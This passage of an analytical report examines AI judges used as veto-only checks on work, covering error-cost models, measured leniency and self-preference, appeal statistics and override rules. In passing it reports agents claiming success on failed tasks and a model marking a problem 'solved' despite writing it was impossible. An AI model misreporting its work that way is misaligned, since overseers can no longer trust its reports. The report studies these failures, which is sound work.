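| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69.0% |
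| 2 | 231 | 77 | 75.1% |
| 3 | 165 | 48 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 78.7% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 62.3% |

The first gate rejects about one sound output for every two defects it stops. The second rejects 1.4 sound outputs per defect, and the third rejects 2.3. The share of sound work among outputs that pass every gate peaks at five gates, which together reject 82% of all sound outputs. Further gates remove a larger share of the remaining sound outputs than of the remaining defective ones, because in this example sound outputs that almost every gate would accept are rarer than defects that almost every gate would miss.

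The peak at five gates is a poor guide to how many gates to build because it ignores the sound outputs that the gates reject. If A = 2R, two gates give the lowest total error cost. If A = 20R, discarding all 1,000 outputs would be better than using any number of these gates, since accepting the survivors is worthwhile only if fewer than 4.8% are defective, and even the best set of survivors is about 21% defective.

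Han's results come from mathematics and simulated data, and his model treats the gates as interchangeable, which fits repeated calls to one model better than a mix of different checks. Li and Hai's measurements support his premise for repeated calls. When they asked one model the same question several times, the median correlation between its answers was 1.00, and a majority vote of three answers was barely better than a single answer. Han recommends spending on a different model family, a different source of evidence or a check that uses tools. Models from different families still overlapped considerably in Li and Hai's data, so running a program's tests is likely to add more than asking another model to read the program.

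Li and Hai also prove that a chain in which every reviewer must accept ends up rejecting everything, good and bad, as reviewers are added without limit. They propose instead a fixed panel and a set number of approvals that an output needs. They chose that number from the reviewers' measured error rates and the relative cost of the two errors, then tested it on fresh items from the same benchmarks. The total cost of errors was about 16% lower than with a simple majority. Roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from choosing the number by cost while treating errors as independent, and the rest came from modelling the overlap between reviewers' errors. The benchmark tasks had known answers and many contained planted errors, so the gain in real work could be larger or smaller.

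### When a veto costs more than it saves

The case for a veto weakens quickly when refusal itself does harm. Suppose the output is a decision to pay someone's emergency housing grant, and wrongly withholding the money is as bad as wrongly paying it (A = R). If a human reads whatever the AI passes, the AI should reject an output only if the probability that it is defective exceeds 77%. In the running example, only 46% of the outputs it rejects are defective, so the veto would make things worse. Organisations can easily misjudge such cases because the applicant bears most of R, while the cost of a wrong payment appears in the organisation's own accounts.

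Delay raises the cost of human review. Each of the 9,125 outputs that the AI passes must wait for a person to read it, and that reading stops 70 defects. At A = 20R, the review is worthwhile only if reading and waiting together cost less than about 0.15R per output. A reply to a customer can usually wait an hour, but a price quotation in a fast market may be worthless by then, so a veto-only workflow can lose the value of sound quotations as well as stop defective ones.

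Rare defects are harder to deal with, because the AI goes on rejecting 5% of sound outputs however few defects there are to find. If q is the defect rate, the veto in the running example pays when

A / R > 0.05(1 − q) / 0.24q

where 0.24 is the share of defects that the AI catches and the human would have missed. At a 5% defect rate, A must be about 4 times R. At 1% it must be about 21 times R, and at 0.1% about 208 times. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, take this to its limit and conclude that for an extremely good set of projects "any scrutiny is entirely undesirable".

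That conclusion assumes the size of the losses stays fixed. If one defective output in a thousand could cause a fatal accident, A may well exceed 208R and the veto would still be worth having. But the break-even ratio depends on the defect rate, which is difficult to measure. An organisation that sees two defects in 1,000 outputs cannot be confident whether the true rate is 0.1% or 0.2%, and at 0.2% the break-even ratio is about 104 instead of 208. Doubling the evaluator's false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% would also double each of these ratios.

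## How reliable an AI judge's rejections and passes are

Another argument for giving an AI judge only a veto is that its rejections are easier to check than its passes. When the judge rejects an output, it can name a flaw, and an organisation can act on the rejection after a person quickly confirms that flaw. A pass implies that the output has no flaws, so the organisation has to take it on trust unless a person reviews the whole output again.

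### Flaws that a person can check

The argument is strongest when the judge supplies a failing test case. Suppose a judge rejects a program that calculates delivery charges because it adds postage to an order of exactly £50, which the specification says should ship free. An engineer can run the program on that order and see the result in seconds. The engineer should also check that the specification says this, but that only means reading one line. If the judge instead passes the program after 40 successful tests, rerunning them won't show the engineer how it handles inputs that nobody tried.

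A false citation is nearly as easy to check. If the AI judge reports that a legal brief cites a case that does not exist, someone can look up the case. Checking takes longer if the AI judge reports that a real case does not support the point, because someone has to read the ruling.

The judge also needs access to the source. *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), describes how AI judges tend to prefer answers that contain citations, whether or not the answers are correct. Its example is an answer that cites an invented reference work to show that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges scored about 0.2 without the source text, on a scale where 1 means that a judge finds every error and raises no false alarms. With the source they scored between 0.34 and 0.48, which is much better but still far from reliable.

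The argument fails when a judge rejects a press release for its "misleading tone", because checking the rejection takes as much work as reviewing the release. A person has to read the whole release and decide what an ordinary reader would conclude from it, and two people may still disagree. The rejection is easier to check if the judge quotes a sentence and states the false belief it would create. For instance, the sentence might suggest that a product is always twice as fast when it was twice as fast in one test out of 20, which a person can check against the test results.

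Judges also seem to raise more false alarms on questions of this kind. *MARQ* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to review engineering requirements. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the tool became better at detecting faults, but it wrongly flagged sound requirements more often on criteria that depend on context, such as whether a requirement is needed.

Some rejections are as hard to check as a pass. If a judge rejects a contract because it has no termination clause, a person has to search the whole contract to confirm that. A judge can also make part of a pass checkable, for example by listing where each of a brief's 12 citations appears in its source. A person can use the list to confirm that those citations are genuine, but not to assess the brief's reasoning.

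Even an easily checked flaw may not justify a rejection. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had language models check competition proofs and rejected a proof if any check named an error. They read a sample of the rejected proofs that human graders had marked as correct. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine named a critical error that the graders had missed, nine named a slip that the proof's author could easily fix, and two were baseless. Whether a fixable slip justifies rejection depends on the grading standard. Of 20 such rejections by Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 were baseless.

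These samples contain only disputed rejections, so they do not show how often each model is right overall. However, people could tell good rejections from bad ones by reading the stated reasons, even when the judge was poor. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a similar review of judges that checked answers against source passages. Of 25 flags that the benchmark had counted as false alarms, reviewers found that 22 pointed to some other real error, two came from mistakes in the benchmark's labels, and one was unclear.

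### How often judges miss defects

Being able to check a rejection is useful only if the judge rejects defective work, and many judges rarely do. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to write feedback that would help high-school students fix 366 of their faulty programs. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the nearly 6,000 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, because the advice was wrong or referred to code the student had not written.

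Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which Jain and colleagues call an agreeableness bias. This bias is hard to see in overall accuracy because only 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that passed everything would be right 92.5% of the time, while one that recognised 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also rejected the most valid feedback (16%).

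Combining the judges by majority vote did not help. It caught only 19.2% of the invalid items, because the few judges that noticed a fault were outvoted. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a "minority veto", which marks an item invalid if at least a set number of judges reject it. With a threshold of four out of 14 judges, the catch rate rose to 30.9% and the false-alarm rate was 4.5%. They needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

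The minority veto still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback. About a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges, and no voting rule can recover a fault that nobody reported. Letting a single judge veto would raise the catch rate to about 74%, but all 14 judges recognised only 58% of the valid items, so this rule could reject as much as 42% of the sound work. (Some of that 42% comes from judges that returned no usable answer.)

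*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges tend to fail on the same items. On 92 medical verdicts that a specialised decision model got wrong, three language models repeated the wrong verdict 56% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

Repeated checks helped more with mathematical proofs. Huang and colleagues had a model check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stop at the first error. Based on their reported scores, GPT-5-mini's catch rate rose from about 66% to 82%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 15%. Some of the extra false alarms were probably real errors that the human graders had missed. A majority vote among repeated checks made almost no difference. Only one of several checks may catch a subtle error, so a majority vote will usually miss it.

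### Judges of human-rights violations

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, tested judges on a different kind of fault. They wrote 1,124 questions about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether police may detain someone for a crime they might commit. Four chatbots answered, and two of the researchers labelled each answer by whether it respected the right in question. Four models then judged 3,356 answers that the researchers had labelled as clearly compliant or clearly in violation. With detailed instructions, the judges made these errors:

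| Judge | Violations missed | Compliant answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 112 of 1,098 (10%) | 252 of 2,258 (11%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 198 of 1,098 (18%) | 195 of 2,258 (9%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 229 of 1,098 (21%) | 153 of 2,258 (7%) |
| Fanar, a Qatari model | 318 of 428 (74%) | 16 of 1,809 (1%) |

Of the four models, only GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged more compliant answers than it missed violations under every set of instructions. Raad and colleagues write that the other three always had more misses than wrong flags, but their counts show that Gemini had 189 misses and 224 wrong flags with the shortest instructions. Because there were twice as many compliant answers as violations, rates are a better comparison, and Gemini's miss rate was still higher than its wrong-flag rate.

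Three of the judges in Raad and colleagues' study caught far more faults than the judges in Jain and colleagues' study. Their task was probably easier, because Raad and colleagues had removed the borderline answers. When they gave the judges 711 of the borderline answers separately, GPT-4o-mini labelled 62% as violations, while Fanar passed 91%. All the judges had the same instructions, so the verdict on a borderline answer depended heavily on the model.

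Other recent tests also mostly find leniency. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The judges relied much more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots, so they tended to accept a failed attempt if the agent claimed success at the end. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models, 60% to 65% of errors among the three best judges were acceptances of a wrong answer.

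A judge can also reject correct answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared answers to legal questions with an official answer. It caught about 97% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were not specific enough. Having the official answer may explain the high catch rate, since the judge did not have to find faults unaided.

### What a lenient judge's verdicts are worth

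A verdict is informative if it changes the probability that an output is defective. If a judge rejects a fraction c of defective outputs and a fraction f of sound ones, a rejection multiplies the odds of a defect by c / f, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − c) / (1 − f). For a lenient judge, c and f are both low, so c / f can be large while (1 − c) / (1 − f) stays close to 1.

The table applies some of the measured rates to a batch with 5% defective outputs, as in the running example. The second row uses a catch rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, the limits that Jain and colleagues reported for most of their judges.

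| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Defective share of rejected outputs | Defective share of passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 80% | 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| Judge of student feedback | 25% | 4% | 25% | 3.9% |
| Fanar | 26% | 0.9% | 60% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini on human rights | 90% | 11% | 30% | 0.6% |

Fanar and the feedback judge have nearly the same catch rate, so their passes are about equally uninformative. A pass from either lowers the probability of a defect only from 5% to just under 4%. Fanar's rejections are much more reliable than the feedback judge's, because Fanar hardly ever flags sound work. A lenient judge's rejections can therefore be reliable even when its passes are weak evidence that the work is sound.

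Veto-only authority limits the damage from a lenient judge but does not make the judge any better at finding defects. If the feedback judge replaced the AI evaluator in the running example, it would reject 125 of the 500 defective outputs and 380 sound ones. The human would receive the other 375 defective outputs, catch 70% of them and approve the remaining 112 or so. If the judge could also approve outputs, all 375 would go through.

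A human working alone approves 150 defects, and adding the judge prevents only about 38 of these false acceptances. The veto is then worthwhile only if a false acceptance is at least 10 times as harmful as a false rejection, compared with about four times in the original example. The reduction in false acceptances would disappear if the human became less careful and caught 60% of the remaining defects instead of 70%.

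An organisation can ask an AI judge to reject more outputs, but a stricter judge usually rejects more sound work too, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A judge that rejected everything would catch every defect, but its verdicts would not distinguish defective work from sound work.

### Results from newer models

Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may be less lenient. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 recent models engineering problems, some of which were physically impossible. One problem asked for the bending forces left in a steel beam after it had carried a load that would have made it collapse. The correct answer was that the problem could not be solved.

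Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems, GPT-6 Astra rejected 69, and none of the three rejected any of the 70 solvable ones. Some of the impossible problems exceeded the physical limit by only 0.01%. Somewhat older models did much worse. Opus 5 rejected one of 20 impossible beam problems and Opus 4.8 rejected none, although both calculated the collapse load accurately when asked for it separately. In one reply, Opus 5 wrote that the load was beyond the point of collapse but still marked the problem "solved".

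When Yang and Wang asked only whether a load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected every impossible new design, including designs it had accepted when asked for a full solution, and it raised no false alarms. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same with the beams. An organisation can apply this to an AI evaluator by asking one narrow question at a time and by comparing the evaluator's written findings with its final verdict before trusting it.

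These results are encouraging but cover only part of an evaluator's job. The models were solving problems themselves, not reviewing someone else's work, and each impossible problem broke a limit that can be calculated with a formula. A model that recognises an overloaded beam might still fail to notice that a paragraph is misleading. Not all the recent models did well, either, as GPT-6 Luna wrongly rejected 18 of 38 solvable problems.

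### Judges that prefer their own work

Organisations often use the same model, or a close relative, to write work and to check it. If a judge prefers text like its own, its passes tell the organisation even less. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

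average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author's own model

Because first place has the lowest number, a positive result means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Comparing the same answer across judges also keeps good writing from being mistaken for bias. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, so self-preference has persisted in 2026 models. The effect varied widely, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

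On a subset of questions, revealing the authors' names slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the judges were probably responding to style or to shared ideas of what makes a good answer. Hiding the names is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The study does not show which ranking was correct, because the doctors' review of the answers was incomplete.

A veto depends on whether a judge passes or rejects an output, not on how it ranks several. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures how often judges wrongly mark a failed requirement as met, and compares each judge's rate for its own work with its rate for work by unrelated models. The requirements were ones a computer could verify, such as whether a program passes a particular test. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake 1.8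 times as often with its own work, and GPT-5 made it 20 times as often. GPT-5 judged 97% of all requirements correctly, so its ratio compares small error rates. On a test of following instructions, most of the 12 judges also made the mistake more often with their own work, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

Some of this apparent favouritism may arise because a model that gets a question wrong also struggles to recognise anyone else's wrong answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In their reruns of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average. The models tested were older than Ansari and colleagues', so the share may differ for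 current models.

Under both explanations, a model acting as a veto-only judge tends to miss the defects in its own work, but the remedies differ. A judge from another developer should help if the cause is a preference for familiar style. If the cause is ignorance, the new judge helps only if it knows something that the model that wrote the output does not.

Having a different model from the same developer judge the outputs may not prevent self-preference. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their developers' other models, although Llama and Mistral judges did not. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

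An AI evaluator's preference for familiar text could also disadvantage people whose work it checks. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges favoured AI-written medical answers over human ones, apparently because of their length and wording. If the same tendency affects vetoes, the evaluator will reject sound work by people more often than equally sound work by AI.

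## What false rejections cost and who can overrule them

The AI evaluator in the running example rejects only 5% of sound outputs. But sound outputs outnumber defective ones 19 to 1, so 475 of its 875 rejections (54%) are wrong.

If q is the defect rate, the share of rejections that are wrong is

0.05(1 − q) / (0.05(1 − q) + 0.8q)

| Defect rate | Defective outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
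|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 20% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 54% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 75% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 98% |

The number of false rejections barely changes, while the number of justified ones falls from 1,600 to eight. As the people or models submitting work improve, the same evaluator's rejections become less trustworthy. Its overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. At a 5% defect rate, the evaluator judges 9,425 of the 10,000 outputs correctly, or 94%.

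A veto that is wrong 54% of the time can still be worth having if a false acceptance is more than about four times as harmful as a false rejection. But most organisations can't make this comparison because they have no way to estimate how many rejections are false.

### Why false rejections stay hidden

An organisation finds out whether an approved output was sound by using it, but it does not use rejected outputs, so it never learns whether they were sound. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. A judge who refuses bail, for example, never learns whether the defendant would have turned up for trial.

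In the running example, the organisation approves 9,055 outputs, of which 30 are defective. Some of those 30 will break something or annoy a customer, while the 475 sound outputs that the evaluator rejected cause no incidents. Managers who judge the evaluator by its incidents will therefore keep making it stricter. Retraining it on outputs whose results are known doesn't help, because those outputs include none of the sound ones it rejected.

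The most direct remedy is to release a random sample of rejected outputs and see how they turn out. This makes sense only if a defect does little damage or someone can undo it. About 46 of every 100 rejected outputs in the running example are defective, so releasing a sample might be reasonable for product descriptions but reckless for changes to a payment system. An employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom its software had ranked too low for an interview.

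Having a person re-read the sample is safer, but people also make mistakes. A reader who catches 70% of defects would find about 32 of the 46 defective outputs and call the other 68 sound, so the estimated share of wrong rejections would be 68% instead of 54%. If the organisation knows the reader's catch rate from seeded defects, it can correct the estimate, since 32 / 0.7 ≈ 46. The reader should receive the sampled outputs mixed in with ordinary work, without the evaluator's verdict. A sample of 100 gives the share to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about 5.

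### Evaluators that reject everything

Testing an evaluator only with seeded defects cannot show whether it rejects too much, because an evaluator that rejected everything would catch them all. The organisation also has to seed outputs that it knows are sound.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write verifiers, programs that examine a solution to a task and return "pass" or "fail". One verifier might check whether a customer-service agent handled a bank customer's request correctly, and another whether a code change fixed a bug. Yin and colleagues then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions, both valid and invalid, to 222 tasks.

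Under a common set-up, all 19 models wrote verifiers better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected an average of 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Most of the valid solutions they did not accept received an explicit "fail", and the rest received no usable verdict.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score in that set-up, accepting 67% of valid solutions and rejecting 95% of invalid ones. At those rates, the evaluator in the running example would reject about 3,100 sound outputs and 473 defective ones, so 87% of its rejections would be wrong. Real rates could differ a great deal, because the benchmark's solutions are not typical office work and many of the invalid ones are deliberate attacks.

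The false rejections were concentrated in some tasks. For the nine models with detailed records, verifiers that rejected every solution to their task produced 88% to 96% of all false rejections. Yin and colleagues also generated a separate batch of Astra verifiers under four conditions. In each condition, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything and produced 93% to 96% of the false rejections.

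To find out why, Yin and colleagues read the code of 16 Astra verifiers that had rejected valid solutions. Each imposed a condition that the task did not require. One verifier for a banking task rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out the one for looking up a customer's disputes. Another counted the office items in a shop order by searching for keywords. Its keyword list lacked "headphones", so it found two items instead of three and also rejected all nine valid solutions.

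The agents had tested their verifiers but missed these faults. In eight of the 16 cases, they tested only solutions that the mistaken condition happened to allow. In the other eight, they submitted the verifier without seeing it pass a complete valid solution. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain the failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

Telling Astra to reason harder hardly changed its overall score. Each agent could run code in the task's environment only 20 times. In one set-up, Astra used up all 20 runs on 77 of 127 tasks when it worked at high effort, up from 4, which left it less able to test the finished verifier.

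These verifiers wrongly reject outputs, which is the opposite of the mistake made by the lenient judges that Jain and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that a model accepts a plausible answer unless it notices a fault, while a program with a fixed list of conditions rejects anything its writer did not foresee. An organisation therefore has to test its AI evaluator for both kinds of mistake.

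One output known to be sound is enough to expose a verifier that rejects everything. Finding a narrower fault takes several sound outputs that differ in ways the rules permit. Correcting a fault once can prevent many false rejections. Adding the missing tool to the banking verifier's list would remove the cause of all nine false rejections, whereas overriding them individually would take nine decisions and leave the fault in place.

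### What appeals show about removed posts

People often have a good idea of whether their rejected work was sound, so their appeals can reveal some false rejections. Social media has the largest record of such appeals. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users contest the removal of a post. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them. These figures include decisions made by people as well as by software.

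Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tabulates the platforms' official filings for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million decisions for which they disclosed the outcome. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%.

The platforms' own figures for automated moderation suggest that YouTube's rejections are wrong more often than TikTok's, though reversal rates might give the opposite impression. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects these figures for the same six months, including precision, the share of rejections that are correct. TikTok reported 97.6% and YouTube 86%, so by their own accounts 2.4% of TikTok's automated rejections and about 14% of YouTube's were wrong. Reversal rates can't stand in for a random sample because they depend on which users appeal and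 how generously the platform reconsiders.

Facebook's figures are a real example of high accuracy hiding mistakes. Facebook reported 100% accuracy after rounding, although 4% of its removals were wrong and its systems caught only 52% of the content that broke the rules. Accuracy was still high because nearly all posts on Facebook are harmless, and the software correctly leaves them alone.

The platforms calculate these numbers themselves, and some are hard to believe. YouTube reported that its systems caught 0.15% of rule-breaking user content but 99.96% of rule-breaking advertisements. TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, but its entries in the EU's public database show 169 million. Trujillo and colleagues found similar inconsistencies at all eight platforms they studied and advise caution in using the data.

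TikTok's worldwide figures are another check on its precision. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175.3 million videos, 152.6 million of them through automated detection, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8% of all removals, twice the 2.4% implied by the EU figure. The two figures don't conflict, because they cover different places and kinds of decision. The 4.8% leaves out wrongly removed videos that TikTok never reviewed again.

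Even a low error rate affects many people when software rejects millions of uploads. According to Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If 2.4% of those automated removals were wrong, the software wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in six months.

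Users who lose an appeal to the platform can go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. From April 2025 to March 2026, it examined almost 600 removals and disagreed with the platform in 52% of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). When it examined decisions to leave reported content up, it disagreed with 63% of them, so making the software stricter or more lenient across the board would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

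In about two-thirds of its decisions on removed content, the Centre could not examine the post because the platform did not supply it, so it decided for the user by default. Across all types of dispute, 72% of its decisions were defaults. Maynard's tables also show that independent bodies decided 85.5% of disputes against the platform, probably largely because of these defaults. The Centre's decisions are not binding, and platforms do not consistently tell it whether they have carried them out.

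An appeal also needs to give the reviewer something new to consider. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the European Commission's preliminary view that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree with a decision. Meta denies breaking the law. If users can't explain the context of a post, the second reviewer sees only what the first one saw and is likely to repeat the mistake.

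### Rejected job applicants

Employers never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and the applicant may not know that software played any part. According to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*, experts say this lack of awareness is one reason there have been so few lawsuits over hiring software, although surveys find that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring.

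The most prominent lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco. Workday sells software for managing staff and recruitment. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023. He says employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

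ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says some of her rejections wrongly stated that she lacked a minimum requirement. If she is right, anyone who compared her application with the job advertisement could have corrected the mistake in a minute.

Workday denies the claims. It says its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions, and that employers control their own hiring. One of the disputed tools compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advertisement, another rates how well an application fits the job, and the third suggests past applicants for new openings.

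A rating can work as a veto even if nobody calls it one. If 1,000 people apply and a recruiter reads only the 50 applications with the highest ratings, the software has in effect rejected the other 950 people. The records may show only that a recruiter chose from a list. The court has not decided whether Workday's customers used the ratings in this way.

In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the claims proceed, including one that the software can screen out people with disabilities through signs such as gaps in their employment history. In September the plaintiffs asked her to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, potentially millions of people. On 10 November Workday asked her to refuse, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. She had not ruled on either request by mid-November, and the class action hearing is due in March.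 She has not decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

Much of the class action dispute is about whether applicants faced the same evaluator. The plaintiffs argue that Workday's tools apply common screening logic across employers, according to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday replies that each customer chooses and configures the tools, and that there is no evidence the tools assessed most of the applications.

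This point also matters outside the courtroom, because a shared evaluator repeats its mistakes. Suppose screening software wrongly rejects 20% of suitable job applicants. If ten employers screened independently with that error rate, a suitable person who applied to all ten would almost certainly get past at least one. If all ten used the same software with the same settings, about one suitable applicant in five would be rejected by all ten.

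The plaintiffs' legal theory, disparate impact, partly avoids the selective labels problem. They have to prove that the tools produced significantly worse results for a protected group, but not that Workday meant to discriminate. An employer can make the same comparison by calculating how often its software rejects older and younger applicants. The employer needs a record of whom the software assessed and how it rated them, but doesn't need to know how rejected applicants would have performed. The comparison can't identify which individual rejections were wrong.

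### Who may override a rejection

An organisation can let anyone override a rejection, require a written reason, require a second person to agree, or allow no override. The table compares these rules in the running example. It assumes that, where overrides are allowed, a person re-reads all 875 rejected outputs, would release every sound one, and independently catches 70% of the defective ones. It also assumes that having to write a reason deters half of all overrides, justified or not.

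| Override rule | Defective outputs approved | Sound outputs lost | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | 150 | 0 | 875 |
| Written reason | 90 | 238 | 875 |
| Second person must agree | 66 | 0 | 1,470 |
| No override | 30 | 475 | 0 |

Under free override, the veto is only advice, and the human approves 150 defective outputs, the same number as without the AI. The advice can still help, because the evaluator may point out a flaw the human would have missed. If that raised the human's catch rate on rejected outputs from 70% to 90%, the workflow would approve only 70 defective outputs and still lose no sound ones.

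Requiring a written reason for each override is no improvement if it merely makes overriding tedious. Compared with free override, it then prevents 60 false acceptances and causes about 238 false rejections, the same ratio as a veto with no override. The requirement helps if it discourages bad overrides more than good ones, so the reason should answer the evaluator's specific objection. Another person can check "The customer record shows that she did sign the form" but not "reviewed, fine." Written reasons also help staff spot patterns, such as 30 overrides in a month because of the same missing entry on a list.

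Requiring a second person for overrides keeps all the sound work and lets through less than half as many defective outputs as free override, but it needs 1,470 extra readings. Not counting those readings, a veto with no override is better only if a false acceptance does more than 13 times as much harm as a false rejection. The second person must read the output, and ideally should not have the same deadline as the first.

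If no one can override the AI, it makes the final decision on refusals. This is tolerable where a wrongly rejected author can try again, as PROCTOR can when its Teacher rejects an edit. But a rejected job applicant may get no second attempt, and some laws forbid leaving refusals of insurance or benefits to an AI.

### When people stop reading the alerts

Frequent false alarms also change how people respond to true ones. For example, hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, but they can usually override the warnings. Published studies have typically found that doctors override from about half to more than 90% of these warnings, depending on the hospital and the type of warning.

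Even careful reviewers can have a high override rate. In the running example, a human who re-read every rejection attentively would override 595 of the 875, or 68%. If only 1% of outputs were defective, that human would override 90% of the rejections. A doctor may likewise override a warning about two drugs because the patient has taken them together for years without trouble. But after many needless warnings, the doctor may dismiss a serious one without reading it, a danger often called alert fatigue.

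How many defective outputs get through depends on what an override does. Suppose people dismiss 90% of the evaluator's rejections unread. If an override also counts as approval, 360 defective outputs go through without human review and another 30 get past both the evaluator and the human reviewer, for a total of 390. Without the evaluator, the total would be 150. If an override only sends the output to the usual human review, and that review stays as careful as before, the total is about 138.

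An organisation can also have the evaluator reject fewer outputs. If a stricter standard of proof cut its catch rate from 80% to 60% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the evaluator would reject 300 defective outputs and 95 sound ones, so only 24% of its rejections would be wrong. With no override, the workflow would approve 60 defective outputs instead of 30, but it would lose 380 fewer sound ones. The original setting would be better only if a false acceptance did more than about 12.7 times as much harm as a false rejection. The evaluator can still add its weaker objections as comments, which the human approver can read without overriding anything.

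## How much work is left for the human approver

Under veto-only authority, a person has to read every output that the evaluator passes, which is 9,125 of the 10,000 in the running example. At 15 minutes each, the reading takes about 2,281 hours, compared with 2,500 hours if people read everything. The veto saves about 219 hours, or just under 9%.

Suppose N outputs arrive, reading one takes time t, the evaluator rejects a share r of them, and people re-read a share h of the rejections on appeal. The human workload is

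N × t × (1 − r(1 − h))

If people review appeals against all 875 rejections, h is 1 and the veto saves no reviewer time. An appeal may also take longer than an ordinary reading, because the reviewer has to consider the evaluator's objection as well as the work. At 20 minutes each, the appeals would take 292 hours, and the workflow would need 73 hours more than human review alone. The veto also saves no time if authors repair and resubmit everything the evaluator rejects, since a person then has to read the new versions.

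Few people review full time. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, and the median developer reported reviewing code for 6 to 10 hours a week. At that pace, 2,280 hours of reading would take 230 to 380 people one week.

### Better work leaves less time to save

The rejection rate depends on the defect rate q, the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate f:

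r = cq + f(1 − q)

As the people or models producing the work improve, q falls and the evaluator rejects fewer outputs, so human approvers have more to read. The table uses the same evaluator as the running example and assumes that nobody appeals.

| Defect rate | Outputs people read | Hours saved by rejecting defective outputs | Hours saved by rejecting sound outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,000 | 400 | 100 |
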